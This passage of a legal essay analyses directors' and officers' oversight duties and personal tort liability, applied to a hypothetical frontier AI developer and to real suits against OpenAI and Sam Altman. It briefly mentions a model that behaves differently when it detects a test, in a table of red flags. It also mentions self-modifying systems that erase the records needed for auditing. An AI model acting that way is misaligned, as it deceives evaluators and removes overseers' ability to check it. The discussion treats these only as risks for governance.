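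The parties settled one day into the trial, which left the limits of liability unresolved. The *Case Study* by Scott+Scott, one of the shareholders' law firms, gives the terms as $190 million in cash and reforms to Meta's whistleblower program, director independence standards and insider trading policies. The cash is less than 3 percent of the lower estimate of the claim. DLA Piper (2025) suggests that fear of testifying made a settlement more attractive, since Zuckerberg and others would soon have had to give evidence.

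The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026. A $60 million settlement of a related lawsuit in 2020 had not resolved Marchand's claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025) explains. Some of the testimony closely resembled the invented case. A company vice president said that Blue Bell found possible listeria in its products in 2011, but that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sent the ice cream out for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026).

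That testimony is damaging to the chief executive, but it does not prove what the rest of the board knew. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), written while the parties awaited a ruling, describes a win for the directors as highly probable, although the evidence about Blue Bell's reporting system had concerned the court.

Directors have difficulty ending such a case before trial once it survives a motion to dismiss. In August 2026, Teligent's directors asked for permission to seek judgment on the documents alone. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) responded that this is ordinarily inappropriate when the dispute is about motive or intention, because a judge can assess these better after hearing witnesses. A shareholder whose case survives the motion to dismiss can therefore often get a settlement, even if the chance of winning at trial is small.

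### A danger that no law forbids

The attack on the hospital in the hypothetical case is a crime, but releasing a model that could help with it may not be. It is unclear whether the directors' duty of oversight covers this kind of danger.

The ruling that helps directors most concerned the 2020 cyberattack on SolarWinds, a software company. Attackers hid malicious code in one of its updates and used it to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. SolarWinds' board had assigned cybersecurity to a committee, but the full board heard nothing about cybersecurity for roughly two years before the attack was discovered. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2023.

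The trial judge distinguished legal compliance from business risk. Directors have no discretion to let the company break the law, so a judge can fairly ask whether they tried to prevent it. But unless a statute or regulation requires particular precautions, how much to spend on stopping criminals is a matter of business judgment. He observed that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, although he could imagine an extreme case in which bad faith might make them liable.

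Judges have a practical reason for drawing this line. When there is a statute, they can look to it for what the directors should have done. Without one, they would have to decide after the hospital attack how many more days of testing were worth the cost, which is the kind of question the business judgment rule keeps them from deciding.

Marchand and the first Boeing case give shareholders some support. In both, the directors pointed to compliance with regulations, and the court replied that this did not show that the board itself was overseeing safety. The judges were concerned about contaminated food and crashing airplanes as well as missing paperwork. But food and aviation are heavily regulated, so neither case shows what a court would do about a danger that regulators had not addressed.

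Zurn's 2026 opinion contains support for both sides. It quotes the 2024 TransUnion decision, which requires the risks that directors ignored to be obvious and material legal violations. But it also defines a red flag as a sign that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma." A shareholder suing over the hospital attack would rely heavily on the word "otherwise", which suggests that a red flag need not involve a legal violation.

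The shareholder could also argue that SolarWinds is the wrong comparison, because the judge there was discussing crimes against the company's own interests. In the invented case, the criminal used the company's product against a stranger. On this view, the company's directors are more like Boeing's directors, whose company's product killed passengers, than like the directors of a company that was itself the victim of a crime.

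Courts may well treat the two types of claim differently. If a frontier developer's directors had never set up a way to learn about dangerous capabilities, they would closely resemble Blue Bell's directors, and it would be odd to excuse them because Congress had not yet passed a law. If they had learned of a danger that broke no law and decided to accept it, a judge would probably treat that as business judgment, however badly it turned out. These are predictions, and Stanford Law School, which calls the safety of self-improving AI a plausible candidate for mission-critical treatment, acknowledges that no court has yet held that it is mission-critical.

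The distinction between legal and business risk gives directors the least legal reason to worry about new dangers, because lawmakers have not had time to regulate them. In an established industry, regulations already cover many of the worst hazards, so the distinction roughly tracks how serious a hazard is. It tracks seriousness much less well in AI, where a company may be the first to discover what its model can do.

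### Knowingly breaking the law for profit

An explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners in 2010. Shareholders alleged that the company's chief executive, who dominated the board, knowingly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs and was openly aggressive toward regulators. In 2011, the Court of Chancery found it plausible that Massey's leaders had acted in bad faith by routinely breaking the law for profit.

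Directors who know about legal violations and approve of them are disloyal, even if the reporting system worked perfectly. No one can be loyal to a Delaware company by knowingly making it seek profit through illegal conduct.

Zurn describes this as the most extreme form of an oversight claim. The law professor Robert Rhee would separate the two. In an October 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, he lists four distinct theories of corporate bad faith: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of law, breach of the duty of oversight, and waste of company assets. Rhee's division seems clearer for a release decision, because a shareholder who can prove that directors knowingly approved an illegal release should not also need to show that they failed to monitor something.

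Massey's shareholders never got a judgment. In 2011, the judge declined to block the company's sale to a competitor, and the right to bring the derivative claims passed to the buyer. The Court of Chancery dismissed the remaining suit in 2017.

Claims modeled on Massey are hard to plead. The shareholders in the second Boeing case argued that the board had approved a production schedule that the company could not meet safely or legally. Zurn replied that production targets are business decisions, and that Boeing had delayed increases in production when defects or regulators' orders required it. Courts would probably treat a launch date the same way. A developer that had postponed earlier models over safety problems could cite those delays as evidence that it didn't put the schedule ahead of the law.

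The TransUnion ruling shows that even an actual violation by a company may not be enough to make its directors liable. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had agreed with a federal regulator to change how it marketed credit scores, and the regulator later accused it of breaking the agreement. Shareholders claimed that the directors had deliberately allowed this. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, finding that imperfect compliance is far from deliberate lawbreaking. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* draws a more cautious lesson from the ruling, advising directors that an oversight system is only the first step and that they can still face liability if they fail to act on known problems.

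### When the safety framework has legal force

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Before the statute, if a developer released a model without its promised safeguards, its directors could say that they had reconsidered a business risk. Such a release may now also break the law, so a report that the company is about to skip a required safeguard is a warning about legal compliance. Directors who approve the release anyway are closer to Massey's directors than to SolarWinds'.

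Stanford Law School therefore advises a company's general counsel to present the safety of self-improving systems to the board as a compliance and safety obligation, not as a business risk. If the general counsel tells directors that a design choice will make a system impossible to monitor, and they proceed without adequate controls, a shareholder would have specific facts from which to plead bad faith. A general counsel concerned mainly with protecting the directors may be reluctant to follow this advice, even though it would protect the public.

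The statute changes less than it might because each company writes its own framework. A framework that forbids release above a defined test score gives a judge a definite rule to apply, but one that promises "appropriate" safeguards leaves directors with nearly as much discretion as they had before. Directors who honestly believe that a release complies with the framework do not act in bad faith, even if a regulator later disagrees. Personal liability could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, which would reduce safety.

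A shareholder also has to connect the directors' bad faith to the company's loss. If the developer skipped a required report to the state but the report had nothing to do with the hospital attack, the violation wouldn't help the shareholder recover the settlement.

### How far the duty reaches AI

Lawyers who write about AI and oversight mostly agree on the standard but disagree on how often it will matter in practice. Meson, writing about businesses generally, calls a company's decision to build or deploy AI "a Caremark event" because the duty applies before anyone switches the system on. That is true in the sense that directors should think about oversight early, but the description fits a frontier developer much better than most businesses, for which a bad chatbot is not a mission-critical risk.

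Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that AI changes how directors prove good faith, but not what the law requires of them. His main concern is companies that use AI to decide which problems reach the board. Directors can't consciously disregard a warning that the software never produced, but they can disregard evidence that the software is failing. *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera's shorter version of the argument, calls such evidence "second-order red flags". Examples include a number of alerts that stays the same without explanation and a mismatch between what the system reports and what whistleblowers or regulators say.

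Matera's point applies to developers that use one model to check another. Suppose an automated grader reports that a new model refused every dangerous request, while outside testers found several that it answered. The directors then know that at least one of their sources is unreliable, even if they don't understand why the results differ. Under Matera's approach, carrying on without asking why could support an inference of bad faith.

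A Stanford Law School post considers a more unusual danger: when a system rewrites its own code or training procedures, each change may erase the records needed to work out what happened, leaving management with nothing to audit or report. The post argues that companies choose this outcome when they turn off logs to improve performance or let a model deploy its own changes without human approval. It then claims that deliberately saving money on monitoring makes bad faith easier to establish. This is doubtful, because spending less than critics would like is usually a business judgment. The post also makes a stronger version of the claim, which requires proof that someone warned the directors.

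Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, classifies oversight suits and concludes that the supposed revolution in board duties is mostly rhetoric. Boards have changed their practices in response to Caremark, but Delaware courts rarely impose liability. If directors overestimate their legal risk, the doctrine may improve oversight while burdening them very little. That effect could fade as their lawyers read more decisions like the second Boeing ruling.

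The Delaware Supreme Court may soon say more about good faith. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that in October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a plan to preserve the voting control of Cloudflare's founders, because it found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove a special committee had acted to appease the founders. The Supreme Court accepted an early appeal in November, with good faith at issue, according to headlines collected by the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Although this isn't an oversight case, a ruling on when deference to founders amounts to bad faith could matter to a safety committee that approves a release mainly because the chief executive wants it.

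### The other directors in the invented case

The outcome for the other directors would depend mostly on what they knew before the release.

| What the other directors knew | Best claim against them | Likely result of a motion to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and they had no arrangement for hearing about safety tests | No system | The claim survives if the judge treats model safety as mission-critical |
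| Nothing, because the chief executive broke a rule requiring her to report the results | None | Dismissal |
| The model was near the danger level and the head of safety wanted two more weeks | Ignored red flag | Probably dismissal |
| The model had passed the danger level and would go out without safeguards required by law | Ignored red flag or knowing violation of law | The claim probably survives |

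The directors whom the chief executive deceived are in the safest position, because they had a reporting system and she alone defeated it. The shareholder would do better to sue her, since officers owe their own duty of oversight within the areas they manage. But the innocent directors would normally control that claim too.

Directors who heard about the request for two more weeks would probably escape liability because the model had not reached the danger level and the framework did not yet require extra safeguards. Their position would be stronger still if they had asked the chief executive why she was refusing. The shareholder's best reply would be that the directors knew the head of safety had made similar requests before several earlier releases and had never asked what the concerns were. That pattern would suggest that the directors had chosen not to learn about a risk rather than to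 accept it.

What the tests measured also matters. If they measured the model's skill at breaking into computer networks, the warning closely matches the attack on the hospital. If they measured its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, the directors may have ignored a serious red flag, but the shareholder would probably lose because the warning was about a different disaster.

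## Officers' oversight duty within their own area

A typical board meets six to ten times a year, while officers work every day, so officers will usually learn that a model is dangerous before the board does. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers owe a duty of oversight, which no Delaware court had expressly held before. Under his ruling, an officer must try in good faith to set up a way of learning what is happening in her own area. She must also deal with any red flags she finds there or report them to a more senior officer or the board.

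O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) describes the decision as consistent with earlier Delaware rulings on oversight and on officers' fiduciary duties. Many practitioners and academics already believed that officers had this duty. For release decisions, the ruling is mainly useful because it explains who is responsible for passing on which warnings.

### The claim against McDonald's head of human resources

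David Fairhurst became Global Chief People Officer of McDonald's in 2015, with day-to-day responsibility for human resources. Shareholders alleged that he and the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, encouraged a heavy-drinking culture at headquarters and that his department ignored complaints of sexual harassment. In October 2016, more than a dozen restaurant workers filed complaints with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and employees in over 30 cities walked out. More complaints and a ten-city strike followed in 2018.

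Fairhurst's own behavior was part of the problem. At a staff party in November 2018, he pulled an employee onto his lap in front of more than 30 colleagues. The board's audit committee took away half his bonus for the year and had him sign a "last chance" letter. The board fired him a year later, apparently after another incident.

The shareholders claimed that Fairhurst had ignored red flags, not that he lacked a reporting system. He asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that only directors owe a duty of oversight and that the allegations were too weak in any event.

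Laster rejected both arguments. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that the head of human resources did not know about the problem after walkouts in 30 cities. He inferred that Fairhurst had chosen to ignore it, partly because Fairhurst was himself accused of harassment and partly because the documents that McDonald's had given the shareholders contained no sign that he had reported the problem to the directors before June 2019. That month Fairhurst helped write a memorandum to a board committee about the company's response, and Laster accepted that Fairhurst might not be liable for his conduct in 2019.

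Few safety executives will have personally committed the wrong they failed to report. A plaintiff suing one would have to rely more on the missing reports. That makes the case harder, because an executive may also have stayed silent out of an honest belief that the problem was minor.

### Why officers owe the duty

Much of Laster's reasoning comes from *Caremark*. Directors cannot supervise a company without timely information, and they depend on officers to supply it. Officers need the same information for their own decisions. *Caremark* also cited the federal sentencing guidelines, which give a convicted company credit for an effective compliance program. Under those guidelines, senior executives as well as directors are expected to take responsibility for the program.

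Precedent pointed the same way, since officers already owed the same fiduciary duties as directors, and nobody disputed that directors' duties include oversight.

Officers are also agents of the company, which gives them a separate duty to report upward. An officer must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the company would want to have. This duty covers facts she should know as well as those she does know.

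Laster's most persuasive argument is practical. He imagines an officer telling the board that gathering information and reporting red flags are not part of the job. The directors would quickly correct or replace that officer. But if the law agreed with the officer and his silence badly damaged the company, the board could fire him but could not recover any of the loss.

Bainbridge (2023), in *Delaware Court's McDonald's Opinion*, objects to the ruling because it rests on *Caremark*, which he thinks was wrong from the outset. His objection applies to directors as much as to officers. If part-time directors must respond to warnings, it is hard to explain why the full-time managers who receive those warnings first should not.

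### How far an officer's area extends

The board oversees the whole company. Laster expected the chief executive and the chief compliance officer to have similarly broad responsibilities, but most officers have narrower ones. For example, a chief financial officer must try to set up reliable financial reporting, but the head of sales need not. The board can also change each officer's responsibilities.

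Officers normally have to respond only to red flags within their own area. But Laster wrote that an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law can't dismiss it as "not in my area." He also suggested that any officer might have to report a sufficiently prominent red flag.

It is uncertain how far courts will apply the exception. Laster did not need it to decide the McDonald's case, because the warnings there fell squarely within Fairhurst's area, and he introduced it as something one could imagine. It is easiest to apply to illegal conduct. If a developer's head of marketing learns that the company is about to release a model without a safeguard that a statute requires, she would be unwise to say nothing, even though she has no responsibility for safeguards. If the release is lawful and the model is merely close to a danger level, she could more reasonably assume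 that the safety staff are dealing with it.

### Why carelessness is not enough

Laster required proof of bad faith to hold officers liable for oversight failures, though he could have set a lower bar. Officers know their areas better than outside directors do and earn much more for their work, and some scholars argue that officers should be liable for ordinary negligence, as other agents are. The reasons behind the business judgment rule weigh against a lower bar, as does the fact that the damage to a large company can far exceed anything one person could pay. Laster observed that Delaware courts usually find these protective arguments more convincing.

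The 2022 statute on officer exculpation made this choice more debatable. The statute does not cover claims that belong to the company, so the legislature might have wanted officers to be liable for careless oversight too. Laster thought the statute could instead be read as preserving liability for careless actions, since people generally blame someone more for a harmful act than for a failure to act.

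At a frontier developer, this distinction gives more protection to those who monitor for danger than to the person who orders a release. Gross negligence may be enough for a claim against the chief executive over a release, because a release is an act. A head of safety who overlooks a worrying test result has failed to act, so an oversight claim against her requires bad faith.

A plaintiff might avoid that requirement by suing under the duty of care in corporate law. Laster cites a 2010 Delaware case, *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner*, which held that an officer could be liable for failing to share important information with superiors if the failure resulted from gross negligence or disloyalty. A plaintiff who could prove only that the head of safety was reckless in saying nothing might therefore still have a claim.

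Officers also take a risk if they don't read the reports they receive. Laster points to a 2018 merger case involving the drug maker Akorn, whose chief executive chaired a quality committee and received its reports but never read them. The judge thought it plausible that the chief executive had consciously disregarded the company's problems.

### How the McDonald's case ended

The shareholders had persuaded Laster that they had a valid claim against Fairhurst, but they still had to show that they were entitled to bring it. They hadn't asked the board to sue him and instead pleaded demand futility, arguing that nine directors could not judge the claim impartially because they faced a substantial risk of liability on claims closely entwined with it.

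Laster dismissed the claims against the directors on March 1, 2023. The shareholders had criticized the board's response to the warnings, but according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors*, that did not amount to an allegation of bad faith. Without a valid claim against the directors, the argument for demand futility also failed. Laster's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023), issued the same day, dismissed the claim against Fairhurst and ended the case.

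Fairhurst therefore won because the shareholders could not bypass the board. The claim still belonged to McDonald's, and the order barred only the named shareholders from bringing it again. If Laster had instead found that officers owe no duty of oversight, the company could not have sued Fairhurst on that ground either.

Laster had described this arrangement in his January opinion. In his view, the rules on demand already protect officers from a flood of shareholder suits by leaving the board in control of the claim, so officers don't need a further rule that the duty does not exist. This protection is weakest when the directors have also behaved badly. A board that responded promptly to a warning about a model would keep control of any claim against an officer who had hidden earlier warnings from it. If the directors had helped the officer hide warnings, the board might lose control of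 the claim, which would expose both the directors and the officer to a shareholder's suit.

### A company that sued its own former president

In *Segway v. Cai*, the company itself sued its former president, Judy Cai, so the plaintiff did not have to overcome the board's authority over whether to sue. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Court of Chancery Emphasizes High Bar for Oversight Claims Against Officers* (2023), this was the first Delaware decision to analyze an officer's duty of oversight after McDonald's.

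Segway alleged that Cai ignored problems with customers, which left the company with more unpaid bills and lower profits, and that she neither fixed the problems nor told the board. The D&O Diary's *Delaware Court High Barrier for Oversight Claims Against Officers* (2023) reports that the complaint said she "knew or should have known" about them. That wording would fit a negligence claim but does not establish bad faith, because someone who merely should have known about a problem did not consciously ignore it.

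Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the case in December 2023 because Segway had not adequately alleged bad faith, or even any wrongdoing, according to Potter Anderson's *Segway Inc. v. Hong Cai*. Sidley's *Bad Things Can Happen to Corporations* reports that she also corrected what she called the "misimpression" that oversight claims are easier to plead against officers than against directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the ruling means that officers face no oversight liability for inattention to routine business risks.

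The decision is reassuring for an officer who manages badly, but it is less relevant to one who conceals a dangerous test result. The case concerned unpaid bills, a very ordinary business problem, so Will did not have to decide whether an officer can be liable for ignoring a danger that is lawful but could kill people.

The D&O Diary notes that the judge emphasized that Segway had pleaded a breach of the duty of oversight, not the duty of care. A developer suing a former chief executive over a reckless release would probably plead both, since a duty of care claim would not depend on proving bad faith.

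### Why a board, a new owner or a bankruptcy trustee can sue more easily

An officer is at greater risk when the company itself sues her, because it does not need to establish demand futility. To survive a motion to dismiss, it only has to allege facts on which it could conceivably win. The complaint against Fairhurst met that test in January 2023 but failed in March because it did not establish demand futility.

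Directors may still be reluctant to sue an officer. She may be a longtime colleague, and her lawyers could use the lawsuit to look for evidence that the directors knew as much as she did. A buyer that replaces the board has fewer such ties, provided control passes to different people. Elon Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI when one bought the other, so that purchase would do little to make a lawsuit against xAI's executives more likely.

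A bankruptcy trustee, whose job is to recover money for the failed company's creditors, has the most reason to sue. Laster pointed out that a trustee can bring the company's claims without having to show demand futility, has no past ties to the officer, and need not worry about exposing himself to liability.

Trustees had brought oversight claims against officers that survived motions to dismiss well before McDonald's. In 2008, a Delaware bankruptcy court allowed a trustee to proceed against the general counsel of World Health Alternatives. The trustee alleged that the general counsel should have set up a system capable of detecting false statements in the company's financial reports. The company was incorporated in Florida, but the court looked to Delaware law for guidance.

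The Tower Air case of 2005 is closer to a release decision. The airline's trustee alleged that its Director of Safety told the officers about poor aircraft maintenance and missing repair records, and that they did nothing. A federal appeals court allowed the claim to proceed, writing that "[l]ives are on the line" and that only bad faith seemed to explain such passivity. The court was less sure whether the officers could be liable for failing to tell the directors about the problems, and left that question open.

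An executive's exposure to this kind of claim therefore depends partly on how much damage the model does. After a moderate loss, the same directors usually remain in charge and may prefer not to pursue the claim. If the damage bankrupts the developer, a trustee takes control of the claim and has a strong incentive to pursue it.

### Who is responsible for what at a frontier developer

The table applies Laster's approach to typical jobs at a frontier developer. The boundaries are predictions, because the real ones would depend on what the board had assigned to each person.

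| Role | Likely area | Example of a red flag | Who should hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The whole company | The head of safety says that a legally required safeguard is missing | The board |
| Head of safety | Safety tests and safeguards | A model reaches a danger level named in the published framework | The chief executive |
| Security chief | The company's systems and unreleased models | An intruder has copied a model | The chief executive |
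| Research lead | Training and experiments | A model behaves differently when it detects a test | The head of safety or the head of research |
| Person who runs the safety framework | Whether the company does what the framework promises | A team has skipped a required test | The chief executive and the board |

The person who runs the safety framework has the job most like a chief compliance officer's, and so probably has the widest oversight duty after the chief executive. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, whoever runs a compliance program day to day should have adequate resources, enough authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. A developer that wanted to follow the guidelines would let this person go to the directors without the chief executive's permission. Otherwise, they might have to report a missed test through the executive whose launch depends on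 that test.

Some research leads are too junior to count as officers. They are usually still agents of the company with a duty to pass on important information, but the company is far more likely to discipline them for staying silent than to sue them.

A risk can also go unmonitored because each officer thinks it is outside their area. In the invented case, the head of safety might think that watching for criminal misuse of the released model was the security chief's job, while the security chief thought he was responsible only for attacks on the developer itself. Neither would be acting in bad faith if they honestly misunderstood the arrangement. The chief executive would find that excuse harder to use because her area includes both of theirs, so it is in her interest to settle in writing who monitors a model after release.

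### Who met the duty in the invented case

The head of safety probably met her duty when she told the chief executive how close the model was to the danger level and asked for two more weeks. She had no power to delay the release herself, so her main option was to report upward. Her position resembles that of Tower Air's Director of Safety, whose warnings became the basis of a claim against other people.

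An officer would not normally have to go to the board merely because the chief executive disagreed with her. The answer might change if she learned that the chief executive was planning to break the law or deceive the directors, because reporting wrongdoing to the person responsible for it is a poor way to alert the company. In a 2009 case about accounting fraud at the insurer AIG, a Delaware judge inferred that two senior officers should have told the independent directors about misconduct allegedly involving the chief executive. Those officers were also directors, so the case does not settle what an officer who is not a director must do.

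The chief executive received a warning in her own area, held a meeting about it and decided to go ahead. She may have decided badly, but she did not ignore the warning. A plaintiff would have a stronger case by focusing on what she told the board. If a board rule required her to report the test results and she deliberately withheld them, she breached her duty, and the directors could sue her. If there was no such rule, the plaintiff would have to show that she knew the directors would want the results. The published framework would help, because it is hard to claim that a board had no interest in a danger level the company had announced publicly.

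Other officers would probably not be liable. This includes a security chief who saw the results in an internal message, even if they concerned the model's hacking skills, because evaluating the model was not his job and he had no reason to think that the head of safety was neglecting hers.

Suppose the head of safety reads the results and tells nobody, because the chief executive reacted angrily the last time she asked for a delay. Given her role, a judge would readily infer that she understood what the results meant. If her messages showed that she thought the model needed more testing and decided to keep quiet, she would be close to the conscious disregard that Laster requires. Her fear of the chief executive makes her easier to sympathize with, but it is also evidence that she kept quiet deliberately. If she had honestly considered the results unimportant, she would have a good defense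 to the oversight claim.

Her silence would largely protect the chief executive and the directors, who could reasonably rely on a competent head of safety to report problems. They would lose some of that protection if the plaintiff could show that the chief executive had made it clear such reports were unwelcome. The directors would also control the company's claim against the head of safety, so a shareholder who wanted to bring it would probably meet the same obstacle as the McDonald's shareholders. The board could fire her, sue her or do neither. She could also argue that the chief executive would have refused the two weeks anyway, so her silence made no difference to the company's loss.

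Reporting the results would have removed most of this risk, though it would have meant an uncomfortable conversation. The duty therefore gives safety staff a personal reason to send warnings upward, and a warning before launch can still change the decision. It also tempts them to protect themselves by forwarding every test result, and the chief executive might then miss the important one. A short message that identified the result, explained how close it was to the danger level and asked for two weeks would protect the head of safety just as well and be much harder to overlook.

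## Liability to injured people and to the state

Suppose a patient dies because the attack in the invented case shut down the hospital's computers. The patient's family would sue for negligence, starting with the developer. To sue the chief executive as well, they would have to show that she did something wrong herself.

### Taking part in a company's wrong

US courts hold executives personally liable for wrongs they committed, ordered or authorized, even if they were acting for the company. Holding office alone does not make an executive liable for the company's wrongs. For example, if a delivery driver runs over a pedestrian at work, the driver and his employer are both liable. A manager who knew that the brakes had failed and sent the van out anyway is liable too, but a company president who had never heard of the van is not.

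A California appeals court applied this reasoning in *PMC v. Kadisha* (2000), which concerned investors who took control of a company that was allegedly using a competitor's trade secrets. Their new positions did not make them liable for what the company had done, but they could be liable if they took part in the misuse, or knew of it and allowed it to continue while they were in charge.

The chief executive would be liable for her own carelessness, so the family would not need to show that she had abused the company's separate legal status. Such abuse matters when a court is asked to "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring the separation between a company and its owner, usually because the owner has treated the company's money as his own.

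### The condominium board that ordered the lights off

The leading California case on directors' personal liability is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1986. Frances T. owned a unit in a Los Angeles condominium complex during a wave of burglaries there, including one at her home. She asked for better outdoor lighting, got none and put up her own lights. The board ordered her to disconnect them because they broke the complex's rules. They shared a circuit with the existing lights, so cutting the power left the outside of her unit dark. That night an intruder attacked and robbed her.

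She sued the association and its directors. The trial judge dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, but the Supreme Court revived the negligence claims, including those against the directors personally. It held that a plaintiff must show either that a director authorized, directed or took part in the harmful conduct, or that the director knew or should have known about a hazard under the board's control and carelessly failed to deal with it. In either case, she must also prove that an ordinarily prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently.

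The business judgment rule did not protect the directors. The court explained that the rule protects directors when the company or its shareholders challenge a business decision, but does not change the duty of care that directors, like anyone else, owe to other people under negligence law. An exculpation clause would not help either, because Delaware's statute lets a charter limit only directors' and officers' liability to the company and its shareholders.

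The family in the invented case has to prove much less than a Delaware shareholder would, because ordinary carelessness is enough. The chief executive plainly took part in the release, since she authorized it. The dispute would be over whether a prudent person who had seen the test results would have granted the two weeks, and the jury could weigh the risk for itself.

The head of safety would probably not be liable, since she reported the danger and could not stop the release. The other directors' liability is less clear. If they knew nothing about the tests, the family would have to argue that they should have known. That is easier to prove than the bad faith required for an oversight claim, but a court might doubt that part-time directors had real control over one model's safeguards.

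*Frances T.* also helps the family because a criminal did the harm there too. The directors knew about the burglaries, so an attack on a woman in an unlit home was foreseeable. In the invented case, the developer had itself predicted the danger when it named a level of hacking skill that called for extra safeguards.

The comparison is limited because the condominium board made one woman's home less safe, while a developer releases a tool that millions of people use, mostly for harmless purposes. OpenAI has made a similar point in suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. Field reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) that the company argues a chatbot's maker is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. In a related suit, OpenAI said it could not have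 known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiffs amended several of the suits, and in November 2026 OpenAI again asked the federal court to dismiss them, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

If a court accepts these arguments, executives benefit too, because they can't be liable for taking part in a wrong the company did not commit.

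### Physical injury and lost money

California courts are much less willing to hold an executive personally liable for carelessness that causes outsiders only financial loss. In a 1970 case, the president of an insurance agency set the premium on a large policy too low, and the insurer lost heavily. The California Supreme Court held the agency liable but not its president, observing that courts had mostly imposed this kind of personal liability for physical injuries.

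The hospital is therefore in a weaker position than the patient's family. It has lost revenue and paid for repairs, but it has not suffered an injury in the ordinary sense. It might struggle to recover these losses even from the developer, because in 2019 the same court ruled that businesses near a gas leak outside Los Angeles could not recover lost income from the utility in negligence when they had suffered no injury or property damage.

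The distinction between financial loss and physical harm produces odd results for AI. A chief executive might face less personal liability in negligence for a model that helps criminals empty thousands of bank accounts than for one that contributes to a single death. The distinction applies only to carelessness, so an executive who deliberately deceives people can still be liable for the money they lose.

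### The families' suits against Sam Altman

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), drafted by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, makes seven claims, including negligence, defective design and wrongful death.

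The complaint alleges that Altman knowingly sped up the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 while bypassing safety protocols, so it does not rely on his title alone. Its defendants also include up to ten unnamed executives, managers and engineers, some of whom allegedly overrode recommendations to delay the launch for safety reasons. The chief executive in the invented case would fit that description quite well.

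Later complaints make the same accusation more bluntly. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and cut months of testing to one week. The group's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses nearly identical words. The repetition adds little weight, because the group is behind both complaints and also represents the Raines. Both complaints quote an employee as saying that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. If the remark is genuine, it suggests that the company was in a hurry, but a jury would still need evidence of who set the date and what that person had been told.

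OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the Raines' complaint, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* lists other defenses in the filing, including misuse, earlier risk factors in Adam's life and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

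Altman can also argue that strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, applies to businesses that make or sell a product, and that he personally did neither. On the negligence claims, he can say that he approved the launch on his staff's advice. That defense would depend on whether his safety staff advised against the launch, as the families allege.

A judge has grouped the Raine case with 11 others for joint handling in San Francisco, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination concern deaths. The grouping makes Altman's testimony more useful to the plaintiffs, because they would all want to know about the same launch.

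More suits followed in October 2026. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication, sued Altman as well as OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They argue that OpenAI let users override its guidance on medical advice but not its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, and so knew how to build a firmer limit. This argument is stronger against the company than against Altman, unless he helped decide which rules users could override. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, also sued OpenAI and Altman that month, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

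### Florida's suit

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". It alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, and personally chose which features went into production. According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, the state also alleges that OpenAI's documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes, and that Altman overruled the safety staff.

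International Business Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists ten counts in the state's lawsuit: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. The trade practice counts don't require the state to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida can argue instead that OpenAI misled parents by calling the product safe, and can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

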